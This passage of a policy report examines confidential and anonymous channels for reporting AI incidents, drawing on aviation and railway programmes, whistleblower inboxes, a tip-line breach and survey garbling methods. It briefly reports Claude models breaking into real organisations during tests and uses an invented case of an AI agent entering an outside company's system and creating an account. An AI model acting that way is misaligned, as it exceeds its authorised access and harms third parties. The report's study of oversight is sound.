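GAO asked 14 railroads outside the programme why they did not take part. Ten had their own reporting systems. Six disliked the limits on discipline, and some feared that workers would report mistakes just to escape punishment. Five thought the information arrived too slowly. NASA waits at least 30 days before passing on a de-identified report, to protect the reporter, though it can warn a railroad sooner about an urgent hazard. Five doubted that reports would stay confidential. A small freight railroad said it had so few employees and incidents that hiding the reporter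 would be difficult. The FRA and NASA knew of no breach, but a reporter at a small railroad could be identified even if NASA kept its promise of confidentiality.

A railroad's internal reporting system can act faster, but other railroads do not learn from it. The same problem arose in 1974, when one airline's plane nearly hit a mountain and a plane from another airline, which had not learned of the near miss, later crashed into it. The NASA paper on confidential reporting adds that a company may suppress unflattering information, and that staff may be less candid with a company worried about liability.

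Even railroads that joined had trouble getting useful reports. One report read, "I was speeding." In the year to March 2022, NASA needed to call the reporter for 73% of reports and reached them in 60% of those cases. Around 29% of all reports went forward without details that NASA had wanted. Some workers did not answer because they did not recognise the number or worried about confidentiality, and rail rules often forbid using mobile phones at work.

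Political pressure has not been enough to get companies to participate fully. In February 2023 a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. A month later the head of the freight railroads' association wrote to the transport secretary that all seven of the largest railroads had agreed to join the confidential reporting programme (Jefferies, 2023). By the summer of 2025 none had fully joined, although two were running partial trials, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. A working group of railroads, unions and officials had ended in deadlock. A union representative in the group recalled railroad representatives calling the programme a "get-out-of-jail-free" scheme.

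The accident rate at railroads that joined C3RS has since fallen by about 20%, compared with 3% at other railroads over the same period, according to an FRA analysis cited by CBS News. These figures are encouraging, but they cannot isolate the effect of C3RS. Railroads choose whether to join, and those willing to give up some disciplinary power may also be making other safety improvements. Many of the participants are passenger railways, while the largest freight companies are all in the comparison group.

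### A European duty to report

In civil aviation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) instead requires pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff to report certain safety events, through their employer's system or to a national authority. It also provides for de-identification, so that personal details do not go into the national databases from which others learn.

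The receiving organisation may know the reporter's name, so the protection depends on limits on what it may do with the report. Aviation specialists use the term "just culture" for the principle that staff should not suffer for honest mistakes but can still be punished for gross misconduct. The web page *European Union Regulations* highlights the exceptions in Article 16(10), which cover wilful misconduct and cases where someone showed both a severe disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility.

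The European Commission reviewed the regulation five years after it took effect and found that organisations were submitting more reports, and more complete ones. It also found difficulties in putting just culture into practice. A duty to report can therefore coexist with protection for the reporter, but someone still has to decide whether a mistake was honest, and a worried employee cannot be sure in advance what they will decide.

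| | ASRS | C3RS | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA | NASA | Employer or national authority |
| Must staff report? | No | No | Yes, for listed events |
| Can an employer stay out? | It cannot stop staff reporting | Yes | No |
| Punishment it limits | FAA fines and licence suspensions | Employer discipline and FRA enforcement | Employer and state penalties for honest mistakes |

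### Whether the model would work for AI

The railway programme, C3RS, suggests that a trusted receiver is not enough. NASA handles aviation and railway reports in much the same way, but the people reporting fear different things. A pilot's main worry may be a licence suspension, which the FAA can waive on its own. A train driver also fears punishment by the employer, so C3RS needs the employer's cooperation.

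Engineers at AI companies have no government licence to lose, so a regulator cannot offer to waive a licence penalty in return for a report. They fear dismissal, lost equity or a bad name in the industry. A neutral body can help by keeping their names secret, but it cannot stop a company from acting on a correct guess about who reported. Only the company's own promise or a law against retaliation could do that.

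Unions would normally help negotiate and enforce such a promise. They helped win support for ASRS among their members, and they sign the C3RS agreements. Wei and Heim point out that unions are almost absent from the AI industry. They also expect competition to make developers reluctant to share information. Developers have been guarded about their models and training data, and an investigator would need some of that information to explain a failure.

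Confidentiality is also harder to protect in AI because there are few leading developers. If NASA removes an airline's name from a report about a common type of aircraft, many airlines could still fit the description, but informed readers of a similarly anonymized report about an unreleased AI agent may have only a handful of companies to consider. The small freight railroad's objection would then apply to much of the AI industry.

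Expertise is also harder to assemble for AI incidents. NASA's aviation analysts include former pilots, controllers and mechanics who know what an unusual landing looks like. AI harms occur in hospitals, banks, recruitment and private homes, so no single profession could screen the reports. The user in case B, whose chatbot worsened a mental health crisis, would need an analyst who understands psychiatric care, and the contractor in case A would need one who can read server logs.

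Some parts of the model would transfer well to AI. Like ASRS, an AI body could accept reports from anyone without asking employers to sign up, which would avoid the veto that held back C3RS. It could also return reporters' contact details once it has no more questions for them. Neither step requires a licence, a union or a settled definition of an AI incident.

### Proposals for a neutral AI body

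In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto proposes that Congress create an AI Incident Reporting Hub. Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI could voluntarily report both incidents and hazards to it. Robusto would place the hub in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards but does not regulate companies.

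Reporters could reveal their identity to the hub's staff alone, and forms would allow a lot of detail but require little. Robusto wants Congress to guarantee confidentiality in law, a guarantee that would be harder to withdraw than an agency's policy. The proposal would also protect employees from retaliation for reporting credible dangers, an important addition to the aviation model.

Robusto does not explain when the hub would delete a reporter's name, and a promise to keep the name confidential for years protects the reporter less than returning it within weeks. The case for NIST also depends on whose trust matters most. Robusto cites NIST's excellent relationships with industry, including a consortium of nearly 300 organisations, as a reason for companies to report, but an employee accusing one of those companies might find the same relationships worrying.

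Critics could object, with some reason, that such a body would shield companies as well as individuals. Under C3RS, when a railway worker receives protection from FRA enforcement for a reported event, the railroad generally receives it too. NASA also removes company names before publication, so customers cannot see which firm had the problem. An AI developer could encourage staff to use a similar channel, then cite its participation as proof of responsible behaviour while the regulator remained unaware of the events. Wei and Heim raise a related concern that copying the FAA's close cooperation with airlines in AI could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

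Defenders of the model can answer that many of these reports would not exist without the protection, so the regulator loses little information. The FAA can also still punish a violation that it discovers independently. This argument is persuasive for honest mistakes by individuals but much weaker for decisions by management, such as releasing a system after it failed its tests. A new AI body could treat the two differently by protecting the person who reports but giving the company no immunity. Companies would dislike this, and some might discourage staff from using the channel, but they would have less to gain from using it to avoid punishment. Mandatory reports from companies could still go to the regulator.

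### The contractor's report

The contractor in case A, who saw an AI agent enter an outside company's live system, would benefit from being able to report to a body like NASA. An analyst could call to ask how the agent got access and whether it changed anything, then return the contractor's identifying details. The contractor would not have to choose between leaving a name on file permanently and sending an anonymous message that nobody could follow up on.

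The aviation exclusions could cause problems for AI reporting, however. Unauthorised access to a computer system can be a crime, and an analyst might not know at first whether this intrusion was one. Under NASA's rules, a report of a crime goes to the Justice Department with the names still attached. A pilot can avoid this by following the warning on the form, but the contractor, who has done nothing wrong, may be unable to describe the event without describing a possible offence. An AI body would need a rule that let it report the event while withholding a witness's name unless the witness agreed to be named.

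The reporting body would also have to choose carefully whom to alert. Thousands of people might notice a confusing taxiway marking, so alerting the airport doesn't reveal who reported it. In case A, only eight people have access to the logs, so an alert to the developer would narrow the possible reporters to those eight, even if the body waited 30 days to send it.

Contacting the outside company might be safer. Its staff could search their own records for the intrusion and, if they found it, report it to the developer as their own discovery. The developer would then have a plausible explanation for the complaint that did not involve any of the eight. But if the agent had left no trace in those records, the complaint would look like the result of a leak.

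## Anonymous channels and the traces that can identify a sender

NASA's analysts can telephone a reporter because they keep the reporter's name until they have no more questions. An anonymous inbox lets investigators ask questions without ever receiving the name, so nobody can steal it from the receiving body's files. An employer may still identify the reporter from other evidence, such as a record of who opened a file.

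### How an anonymous inbox works

The reporter opens a web form, describes the event and attaches any evidence. They get a long random code instead of registering with an email address. The receiving body's staff read the report and leave questions in an inbox, which the reporter can open with the code to read and reply. The code lets investigators confirm that they are still dealing with the same person without revealing who that person is.

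Suppose the contractor in case A, who saw an AI agent enter an outside company's live system, reports it on a Monday. On Thursday an investigator asks whether the agent changed anything. The contractor logs in the following week and answers that the agent had created a user account. An anonymous letter would not have allowed this exchange. But the body has no address for the contractor, so it cannot replace a lost code or send a reminder if the contractor never logs in again.

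News organisations use SecureDrop, an open-source system of this kind that the Freedom of the Press Foundation manages. As *Crypto-Book* (2014) describes it, sources submit documents through a web page, and a codename links each source's later submissions to earlier ones. Journalists download the files and decrypt them with a private key. Both sides connect through Tor, free software that hides a visitor's network address from the website by passing traffic through several relays. GlobaLeaks, another open-source system, gives the reporter a numerical receipt for the same purpose as the codename.

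These systems can be hard to use. In *Snitches Get Stitches*, Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020) tried SecureDrop and concluded that a novice would struggle to install the Tor browser, reach the right page and store the passphrase safely. Recipients have trouble too. In *CoverDrop White Paper*, Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025) report that a small team of technically skilled staff at the Guardian operates SecureDrop for the reporters, which slows replies.

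### Channels open to people who work on AI

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, opened an anonymous inbox for insiders called the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It accepts reports and documents in any EU language from people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, decide within 14 whether the matter falls within its powers, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

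AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the channel as the world's first for AI professionals and notes that people outside the EU can use it. Three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not an independent source, but it acknowledged that it could not verify how the protections work in practice.

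The contractor in case A could use this inbox if the developer provides general-purpose models. Case A is invented, but real events have come close to it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

The user in case B, whose chatbot worsened a mental health crisis, has no professional connection to the provider. Anyone can complain about certain AI systems through a separate channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but they must give their name and contact details. The Commission says it needs these to assess and handle complaints properly. That only partly explains the requirement, since the Commission's inbox for insiders lets staff ask follow-up questions of people who haven't given their names. But opening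 that inbox to the whole public would probably bring in many more reports that nobody could check.

Companies that build products on another firm's model have a third channel, which also requires them to identify themselves. They must email a signed form, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. A small company might hesitate to sign a complaint against a supplier that could cut off its access to the model.

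In September 2026, New York's attorney general called on AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through the office's whistleblower portal. The office described the portal as confidential, but it also accepts anonymous complaints, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The office also mentioned its power to act on violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that might cover an intrusion like the one in case A.

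The portal predates the campaign. Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019) reported that the office launched it in October 2019 with open-source software and anonymous two-way messages. Users then had to download Tor, and each received a unique code for later messages, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*. The office is still building its AI expertise. It announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 and was looking for lawyers to staff it, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

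Anonymous reporting is less common on forms for outside researchers and the public. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only three allowed anonymity: Anthropic's form on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, the form of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and the AI Incident Database. Google's form and both of OpenAI's did not. Three out of 11 is the more useful figure, because the OECD's reporting framework is not yet a public form. The paper also reports that researchers said they often could not tell whether a channel allowed anonymity.

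Many of these forms exist to find security faults, sometimes for payment, and a researcher who wants money or credit has to be identifiable in some way. That makes the low number less surprising, but it does not help a researcher who fears legal threats. The survey counted a form as anonymous if people could submit it without disclosing who they were, and did not test whether the organisation behind the form recorded their network addresses.

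### Making a report without storing it

Longpre and colleagues also built a reporting system, FLARE-AI. Reporters can fill in its form and download the report without identifying themselves or leaving a copy on the server. They can then keep the file, send it privately, or have FLARE-AI send it to developers, security agencies and incident databases.

The FLARE-AI server keeps no archive of reports that a thief could steal, but the downloaded file can contain identifying details. The technical specification lists a reporter identifier and a timestamp among the core fields, and the example file includes an email address and a creation time precise to a fraction of a second. Reporters may also add session identifiers, which help a developer find the right server log and could reveal which account was active.

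The specification calls for one-way hashing of reporter identifiers. A hash function turns an email address into a string of characters from which nobody can calculate the address. Hashing gives little protection when the list of suspects is short. If the system hashes the address without adding a secret value, an employer can hash the addresses of all eight people in case A and see which result matches the stored hash.

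Automatic forwarding poses another risk for insiders, because FLARE-AI adds the developer of any model named in a report to the distribution list. An outside researcher would usually want this, but the developer is the contractor's client. The report goes out only if the reporter chooses to send it, so the contractor can avoid the problem by checking the list or sending the file another way.

### What can still identify the sender

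Office networks usually log the connections that computers make. Tor hides which site somebody visited, but the network's operator can often see that they used Tor. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues point out that this can sharply reduce the anonymity set, the group of people who could be the sender. They also warn that if six people have access to a document and only one of them uses the encrypted messaging app Signal, leaking the document through Signal may be unwise. A tool that all six use every day could be safer, even if its encryption is no better.

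A home connection avoids the office network but not the employer's software on the device. Companies can install software on work laptops to record the websites visited, the files copied or the contents of the screen. Encryption does not help, because the software can read the text before the browser encrypts it. Some employers also manage parts of their staff's personal phones. The contractor would need a device the developer has never controlled, and even that would not erase the record of how the evidence left the developer's systems.

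The evidence may identify the reporter. A document's metadata can include its author, the time of its last change and the computer that produced it, and an exported log may record which user exported it. Printing the evidence does not reliably remove this risk, because some printers add tiny identifying marks to each page and keep copies in memory.

An employer can also mark documents deliberately by giving each reader a slightly different version. If three sentences each have two wordings, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, enough to give a different copy to each of the eight people in case A. If a published report quoted just those three sentences, the developer could tell whose copy they came from. Retyping the document would remove its metadata but keep the identifying wording. Summarising it would remove both, but an investigator would then have only a description of the evidence.

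Access logs are harder to avoid because the reporter creates the record before sending anything. If the contractor reopens the intrusion log to copy it two weeks after everyone else has finished with it, that access will stand out. Trying to delete the access record would create another one and could itself be misconduct.

Timing can link these records. Suppose the AI Office contacts the developer about the intrusion on 20 June. The developer can list everyone who opened the log in the preceding month and compare the times they opened it with unusual network connections. An inbox adds to the connections, because somebody who submits a report and then logs in separately to read the confirmation, the decision on competence and the final feedback will have connected at least four times. Investigators can reduce this risk by sending their questions in one message and by waiting before they approach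 the developer, though waiting is harder to justify if the agent is still running.

Writing style can also help identify a sender. Eight colleagues have probably exchanged thousands of messages, and one of them may habitually misspell a word or use an unusual name for a component. The contractor could ask a chatbot to rewrite the report in neutral language, but the chatbot's provider might keep the text. In case A, using the developer's own chatbot could put a draft of the report on the accused company's servers.

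### How eight suspects become one

If the report in case A shows that its author was on shift, the number of suspects falls from eight to three. Past behaviour can then make one of the three stand out.

One of the three had complained about the agent's safeguards a month earlier. If a manager thinks this person is four times as likely to have reported as either of the others, the weights are 4, 1 and 1. The chance that the person who complained is the reporter is then 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, and the chance for each of the others is about 17%. If the report had not revealed that the reporter was on shift, the weights would have been 4 for the person who complained and 1 for each of the other seven, and that person's chance would have been 4 ÷ 11, or 36%.

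An anonymous inbox does not change any of these numbers, because they depend on what the report contains and what the developer already knows. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues found the same problem in real cases published by Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. In most of them only a few people knew the facts, and sometimes only one did. The researchers concluded that anonymity technology would help little in such cases. The charity's advice was mostly about finding the right authority to approach.

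Colleagues are also at risk. If the contractor is not the person who complained, the developer's best guess is wrong, and the contractor is safer only because suspicion falls on somebody who never reported anything and may lose their job. A receiving body could reduce this danger by leaving out the details that separate the three from the eight when it contacts the developer.

The contractor may be able to enlarge the group of possible senders beyond eight by waiting. If the developer circulates an internal summary of the intrusion to 60 employees, any of them could have reported what it contains. The contractor would have to limit the report to those facts. Meanwhile, the outside company would go without a warning, and the developer might never circulate a summary.

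### Hiding the fact that anyone is reporting

Encryption hides a message's contents, but an observer can often still see that somebody sent it, and when. With cover traffic, many ordinary users' devices automatically send meaningless messages that look the same as real ones, so an observer who sees a message cannot tell whether anybody wrote it.

Researchers have worked on the idea for years. AdLeaks, a prototype described in *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (2013), used online advertising to generate the cover messages. *Express* (2019) proposed that news organisations add scripts to their websites so that visitors' browsers would send them. The Guardian put a version into practice in April 2025, when it added a system called CoverDrop, developed with the University of Cambridge, to its news app. In outline, CoverDrop works like this:

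1. Every copy of the app regularly sends the Guardian an encrypted message of a fixed length. Nearly all of these are dummies.
2. When a source writes to a journalist, the app encrypts the text so that only the journalist can read it. It then adds a second layer of encryption for a server on the Guardian's premises and sends the result in place of the next dummy.
3. The server removes the outer layer from a batch of messages, discards the dummies and shuffles the real messages. It adds new dummies so that every batch it publishes is the same size.
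4. Each journalist's app downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt everything in it. It succeeds only with messages meant for that journalist.
5. Replies travel back in a similar way. Every reader's app downloads the batches, so downloading one does not mark anyone as a source.

The app also hides its use on the phone itself. Every copy creates an encrypted storage file of the same size, whether or not the reader contacts a journalist. According to the University of Cambridge, the messaging screen looks unused even after the reader has set up an account, so a person who seizes the phone should not be able to tell whether the reader has one.

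Hugenroth and colleagues describe the system's limits. Spyware that records the screen can defeat it, and so can somebody who secretly copies the phone's storage twice and compares the copies. Sources have to trust the Guardian, because whoever holds the server's keys could work out who is sending real messages. The system carries only text, typically a little over 800 characters per message, so a source with documents has to send them by post or through SecureDrop.

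CoverDrop would solve the contractor's problem of a conspicuous Tor connection. If four of the eight people in case A have the Guardian app, all four phones send the same pattern of traffic, so the developer can't tell from it whether any of them sent a message. But once the Guardian publishes the story or asks the developer for comment, the developer knows that somebody talked. The app's millions of readers don't add to the list of suspects, because only eight people could have known about the intrusion.

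An AI regulator has no app that millions of people open for other reasons, so it would struggle to copy the system directly. An employee might attract suspicion just for having a whistleblowing app on their phone. *Express* suggests a solution, in which a single large organisation generates cover traffic for several receiving bodies. A government could, for example, add the scripts to a busy public website. Visitors' devices would then send messages on behalf of a system they had not chosen to join, and somebody would have to explain this to them.

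### When the receiving body is the leak

The people who run a channel can expose its users even if the employer never tries to identify them. In March 2026, Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack* described more than 8.3 million records that hackers had taken from P3 Global Intel, a Texas company. P3 runs tip lines for the police, schools, the US military and Crime Stoppers, a network of programmes that collect crime tips from the public. The records ran from 1987 to November 2025. Because P3 handles tips about crime and school safety, the case is evidence about how anonymous inboxes can fail, but not about any AI channel.

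P3's sales material promised that tipsters would stay anonymous at all times. Much like the inboxes above, P3's gave each tipster an ID number and a password to check on a tip later. Straight Arrow News found IDs and passwords in plain text in the stolen data, along with conversations between tipsters and officials, some of which explained how to collect a cash reward. The data also contained personal information about tipsters, and the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of people they had accused.

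The hackers said they wanted to show that the tips were neither secure nor anonymous, according to a Reuters report that Education Week (2026) cites. Kiprinform's *Hacker claims breach of Navigate360 unit P3 Global Intel* (2026) relays their claim that they got in by taking over a P3 customer's account. If that is true, a weakness at one of thousands of client organisations helped expose the tips sent to the others.

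P3's owner, Navigate360, had hired investigators and told Straight Arrow News that it had not confirmed any access to sensitive information. But the outlet contacted people named in the data, and one confirmed sending the tip attributed to them, which is good evidence that at least some of the records were genuine. At first there was no sign that the hackers would make the data public. By mid-April they had listed a data set of more than 91 gigabytes, according to a Cybernews article cited on *P3 Global Intel Data Breach?*, a page by lawyers seeking people to join a possible lawsuit.

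Several of the stolen tips show why deleting the name field is not enough. One person who reported a family of drug traffickers begged the police not to mention a tip if they made arrests, because the family would know who had sent it. A school report about a child who seemed fixated on weapons, written by adults who were trying to help, used the child's full name throughout.

The hackers also exposed a feature that tipsters could not see. P3 normally did not record tipsters' network addresses, but a client could ask it to start. P3 then kept the addresses for up to 90 days and could hand them over after a formal request in cases of serious misuse, such as a threat to somebody's life. The feature is defensible, since a tip line for schools will receive threats as well as warnings. But Straight Arrow News could not establish what would stop a police officer from using it to find out who had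 accused the officer of misconduct. A receiving body that wants to be able to trace threats should say so on the form, so that people know before they write.

The same question arises about suppliers to AI channels. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives an address for the EU's whistleblower tool that is on the domain of Integrity Line, a commercial reporting product, rather than the Commission's. A specialist company may well protect reports better than a public office, but a reporter has to rely on the supplier's security as well as on the discretion of the three officials who read the reports.

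### Storing nothing or storing enough to ask questions

The safest record is one that nobody keeps, but investigators need somewhere to put their questions. The systems so far make different compromises.

| System | What the operator stores | Can investigators ask questions? | What a thief could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI, download only | No report | Not through FLARE-AI | Nothing from the server, but perhaps the file on the reporter's device |
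| Anonymous inbox | The report, attachments and later messages | Yes, if the reporter logs in | Whatever the operator has not encrypted or deleted |
| NASA's aviation system | The reporter's name and number until NASA returns them | Yes, by telephone, until then | Names of recent reporters |
| P3 Global Intel | Decades of tips and conversations, and sometimes network addresses | Yes | Tips, passwords and names |

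Storing too little information can also fail the reporter. In one of the leaked exchanges, a woman joining the US Army reported that a recruiter had sexually assaulted her, and asked to remain anonymous. An official replied that it would be nearly impossible to investigate without more identifying information. The official could reach her through the inbox, but any useful answer from her would have revealed who she was.

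A reporter can start anonymously and give a name later, but can't take the name back once the receiving body has passed it on. Journalists at the Guardian told Hugenroth and colleagues that sources seldom stay completely anonymous to them as an investigation proceeds, because the journalist may have to confirm that a source works for the company. The source can remain anonymous to everyone else. An inbox gives the reporter time to see how the investigators behave before deciding whether to give a name.

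The number of reports a thief can take also depends on how long the operator keeps them. If an inbox receives 1,000 reports a year, a thief could take 10,000 from an operator that keeps everything for ten years, but only about 500 from one that deletes each report after six months. The EU's AI Office allows itself up to six months to give feedback, so a shorter retention period could close some inboxes before the reporter had an answer. Complicated investigations would need longer, and the operator could extend the period for those cases alone.

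Operators can protect the reports they do keep. They can store a hash of each access code instead of the code itself, which works well because a long random code, unlike an email address, is practically impossible to guess. They can keep the decryption key on a separate computer, so that a thief who breaks into the web server finds only encrypted text. They can also choose not to record network addresses. These measures would have made the P3 data far less useful to the hackers. If operators delete the original logs, though, an investigator who receives a similar report two years later cannot compare it with them.

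## Adding random noise so that no single answer can be held against anyone

An anonymous inbox hides the reporter's name, but anyone who obtains the report can read the allegation and look for someone who could have made it. Survey researchers can give people some protection even when names stay attached to answers, by making a known share of the answers false at random. A single incriminating answer is then not proof against the person who gave it, but researchers can still use the known share to estimate how common a problem is.

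### Randomised response

Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) introduced the method to estimate what share of people belong to a group they would rather not admit to, called group A. Each interviewee spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. It points to A with probability p and otherwise to B, which stands for everyone else. The interviewee answers only yes or no to whether it pointed to their own group. A "yes" may come from a member of A whose spinner pointed to A or from a non-member whose spinner pointed to B, and the interviewer cannot tell which.

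Suppose the spinner points to A 75% of the time and 20% of people belong to A. The share answering "yes" will be about 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 35%. The researcher can work backwards:

true rate = (share of "yes" answers − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 20%

The noise means that more people must be interviewed. If half the population belongs to A, this spinner requires about 400 interviews to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers. But people often lie when asked directly, and interviewing more of them does not correct the resulting bias. Warner compared the two methods for 1,000 interviews in a population where 60% of people belong to A and a tenth of those members deny it if asked directly. With p = 0.7, the spinner's mean squared error (a measure that combines bias and random error) is only 40% of that of direct questions. With p = 0.6, the spinner adds so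 much noise that direct questions have the lower error, even with the lies.

A frightened interviewee can say "no" no matter where the spinner points. As more people do this, a "yes" becomes harder to attribute to the spinner, which gives the next person a reason to say "no". Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023) cite research in which respondents often ignored the instructions and gave the safest answer. They consider the method poorly suited to repeated use in a workplace, where managers can tell staff how to respond.

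### Hard garbling

In hard garbling, the system adds the noise instead of the respondent. It records every "yes" as "yes" and changes a random share g of the "no" answers to "yes". If t is the true share of people who answer "yes", the system records all of them plus a share g of everyone else:

recorded rate = t + g × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (recorded rate − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose 1,000 people answer, g is 0.20 and the system records 260 complaints. The estimated true rate is (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 7.5%, or 75 people. The other 185 recorded complaints come from people who answered "no". An employer who stole the file and punished everyone marked "yes" would therefore be punishing the wrong person about 71% of the time.

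With 1,000 direct and truthful answers, a rate of 7.5% has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of √(0.075 × 0.925 / 1,000), or 0.8 percentage points. With garbling, the standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74 / 1,000) / 0.80, or 1.7 points. The garbled survey would need about 4,300 answers to be as precise as the direct one.

Part of this error arises because the computer might change somewhat more or less than a fifth of the answers. "Blocked" garbling removes that uncertainty by fixing in advance how many answers to record as "yes", such as 200 of the 1,000. In this example it would cut the standard error to about 0.9 points. But it gives less protection if the data leak. If the system picks exactly two answers in a team of ten, three recorded "yes" answers prove that somebody complained.

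Garbling each answer independently has a different weakness. In a small group, the system may not change any answers, according to the *Garbling* page of the survey software Safely Report. If all eight people in case A answered "no" and g were 0.20, there would be a 17% chance of this.

### Acting without a complaint

Noisy records do not protect a reporter if the receiving body's next step reveals the complaint. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game between the head of an organisation, a manager who may misbehave and a worker who may report it. The manager can threaten to punish the worker if an investigation follows. If the head investigates only after a complaint, every investigation reveals that the worker complained. The worker then expects to be punished for reporting and stays silent.

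The solution is to sometimes investigate when nobody has complained. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the worker complains. The head investigates every complaint, and also investigates 20% of the time when there is no complaint. A manager who sees an investigation can then infer only a 36% chance that the worker complained (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20)).

The manager could still punish the worker after every investigation, but this threat would deter complaints less because a silent worker could be punished too. If the punishment is a loss of 200 on the scale used in the earlier decision model, a silent worker already faces an expected loss of 40, so complaining adds 160 rather than 200.

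A regulator could apply the same idea to case A, in which a contractor saw an AI agent enter an outside company's system. Suppose the regulator routinely requests a developer's logs for one randomly chosen week in five, and complaints concern 2% of weeks. If it requested the logs for the week of the intrusion, there would be about a 9% chance that the request stemmed from a complaint. This would mean a lot of extra work for the regulator and the developer, although the routine checks might also find incidents that nobody reported.

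The noise also puts innocent people under suspicion. *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (VoxDev, 2023), by Boudreau's team, suggests mild responses to a garbled complaint, such as sending the manager on a training course or doing a more thorough yearly review. Firing the manager would require further investigation.

Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, found that hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions. Randomised response also worked better than the theory predicted, which weakens the case against it. False accusations caused a small but persistent bias in the estimates of how well the methods worked.

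### The experiment in a Bangladeshi garment firm

The first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory was about harassment by supervisors, so it is evidence about fear at work rather than about AI incidents. Boudreau and colleagues worked with a garment manufacturer with more than 25,000 employees. They tried to recruit 3,578 workers at two of its plants and surveyed 2,245 by phone. They discarded 102 interviews, nearly all because one interviewer didn't follow the data-entry procedure.

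The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which combined three measures in different ways: hard garbling with g at 0.20, extra conversation about family and hobbies to build rapport, and leaving out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. A comparison group answered direct questions without any of these measures.

| Type of harassment | Reported in the comparison group | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
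|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The three increases were almost the same in percentage points. The relative increases differ so much because few people in the comparison group reported physical or sexual harassment. That group had about 400 members, so 1.5% is roughly six people. The increase for physical harassment could plausibly be from 2 to 7 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain any of the three increases.

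Building rapport did not clearly increase reporting. It may have encouraged women and put off men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Removing team identifiers did not clearly help either, though there was weak evidence that it increased reports of physical harassment. Leaving out identifying details can make a leak less dangerous, but these workers responded much more to being able to deny their answers.

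The interviewer also told workers in the garbling groups that the system made it safe to report, which might have caused some of the increase. But the garbling itself seems to have mattered, because when everyone next answered a sensitive question about leave requests without garbling, workers from those groups were no more likely to answer "yes". About 9% of workers in the garbling groups gave a wrong answer to at least one question about how garbling works. When the researchers counted all of these people as having answered "no", the three gains were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

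Boudreau and colleagues accept that this does not settle the question. In a 2025 plan, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, they report that they replicated the main result in two further surveys, and they describe a trial with 5,377 workers that compares direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%. All groups would hear reassurances as similar as possible. To see whether garbling leads people to report things that did not happen, the researchers would also ask about fatal accidents, which they can check against newspaper reports. Boudreau (2026) last updated the trial's registry entry in January, and it contained no results.

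The original experiment also produced estimates for 112 production teams. At least one worker reported threats in 72% of them, sexual harassment in 40% and physical harassment in 25%. In teams with at least one such report, the chance of a second was 8% to 17%, depending on the type of harassment. The researchers conclude that a rule requiring several victims to come forward would miss most cases. However, the estimates rest on about seven workers per team, and teams had 53 members on average. They may overstate how isolated the victims were, because a team's other members may have included more victims.

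Hard garbling also requires workers to trust the people who run it. The interviewers in Bangladesh heard each worker's real answer, and workers had to trust them not to repeat it. An online form has a similar problem unless the reporter's own device changes the answer before sending it. Even then, a reporter who answers "no" might not want the system to attach a complaint to their name.

### Differential privacy for published counts

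An exact published count can also expose a reporter. Suppose a regulator announces that it has received eight reports about a developer. If the developer already knows about seven of them, it learns that somebody else has come forward.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, according to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024). Let M be a procedure that uses randomness to turn a data set into a published result. M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

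Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit, which is zero in the simplest version.

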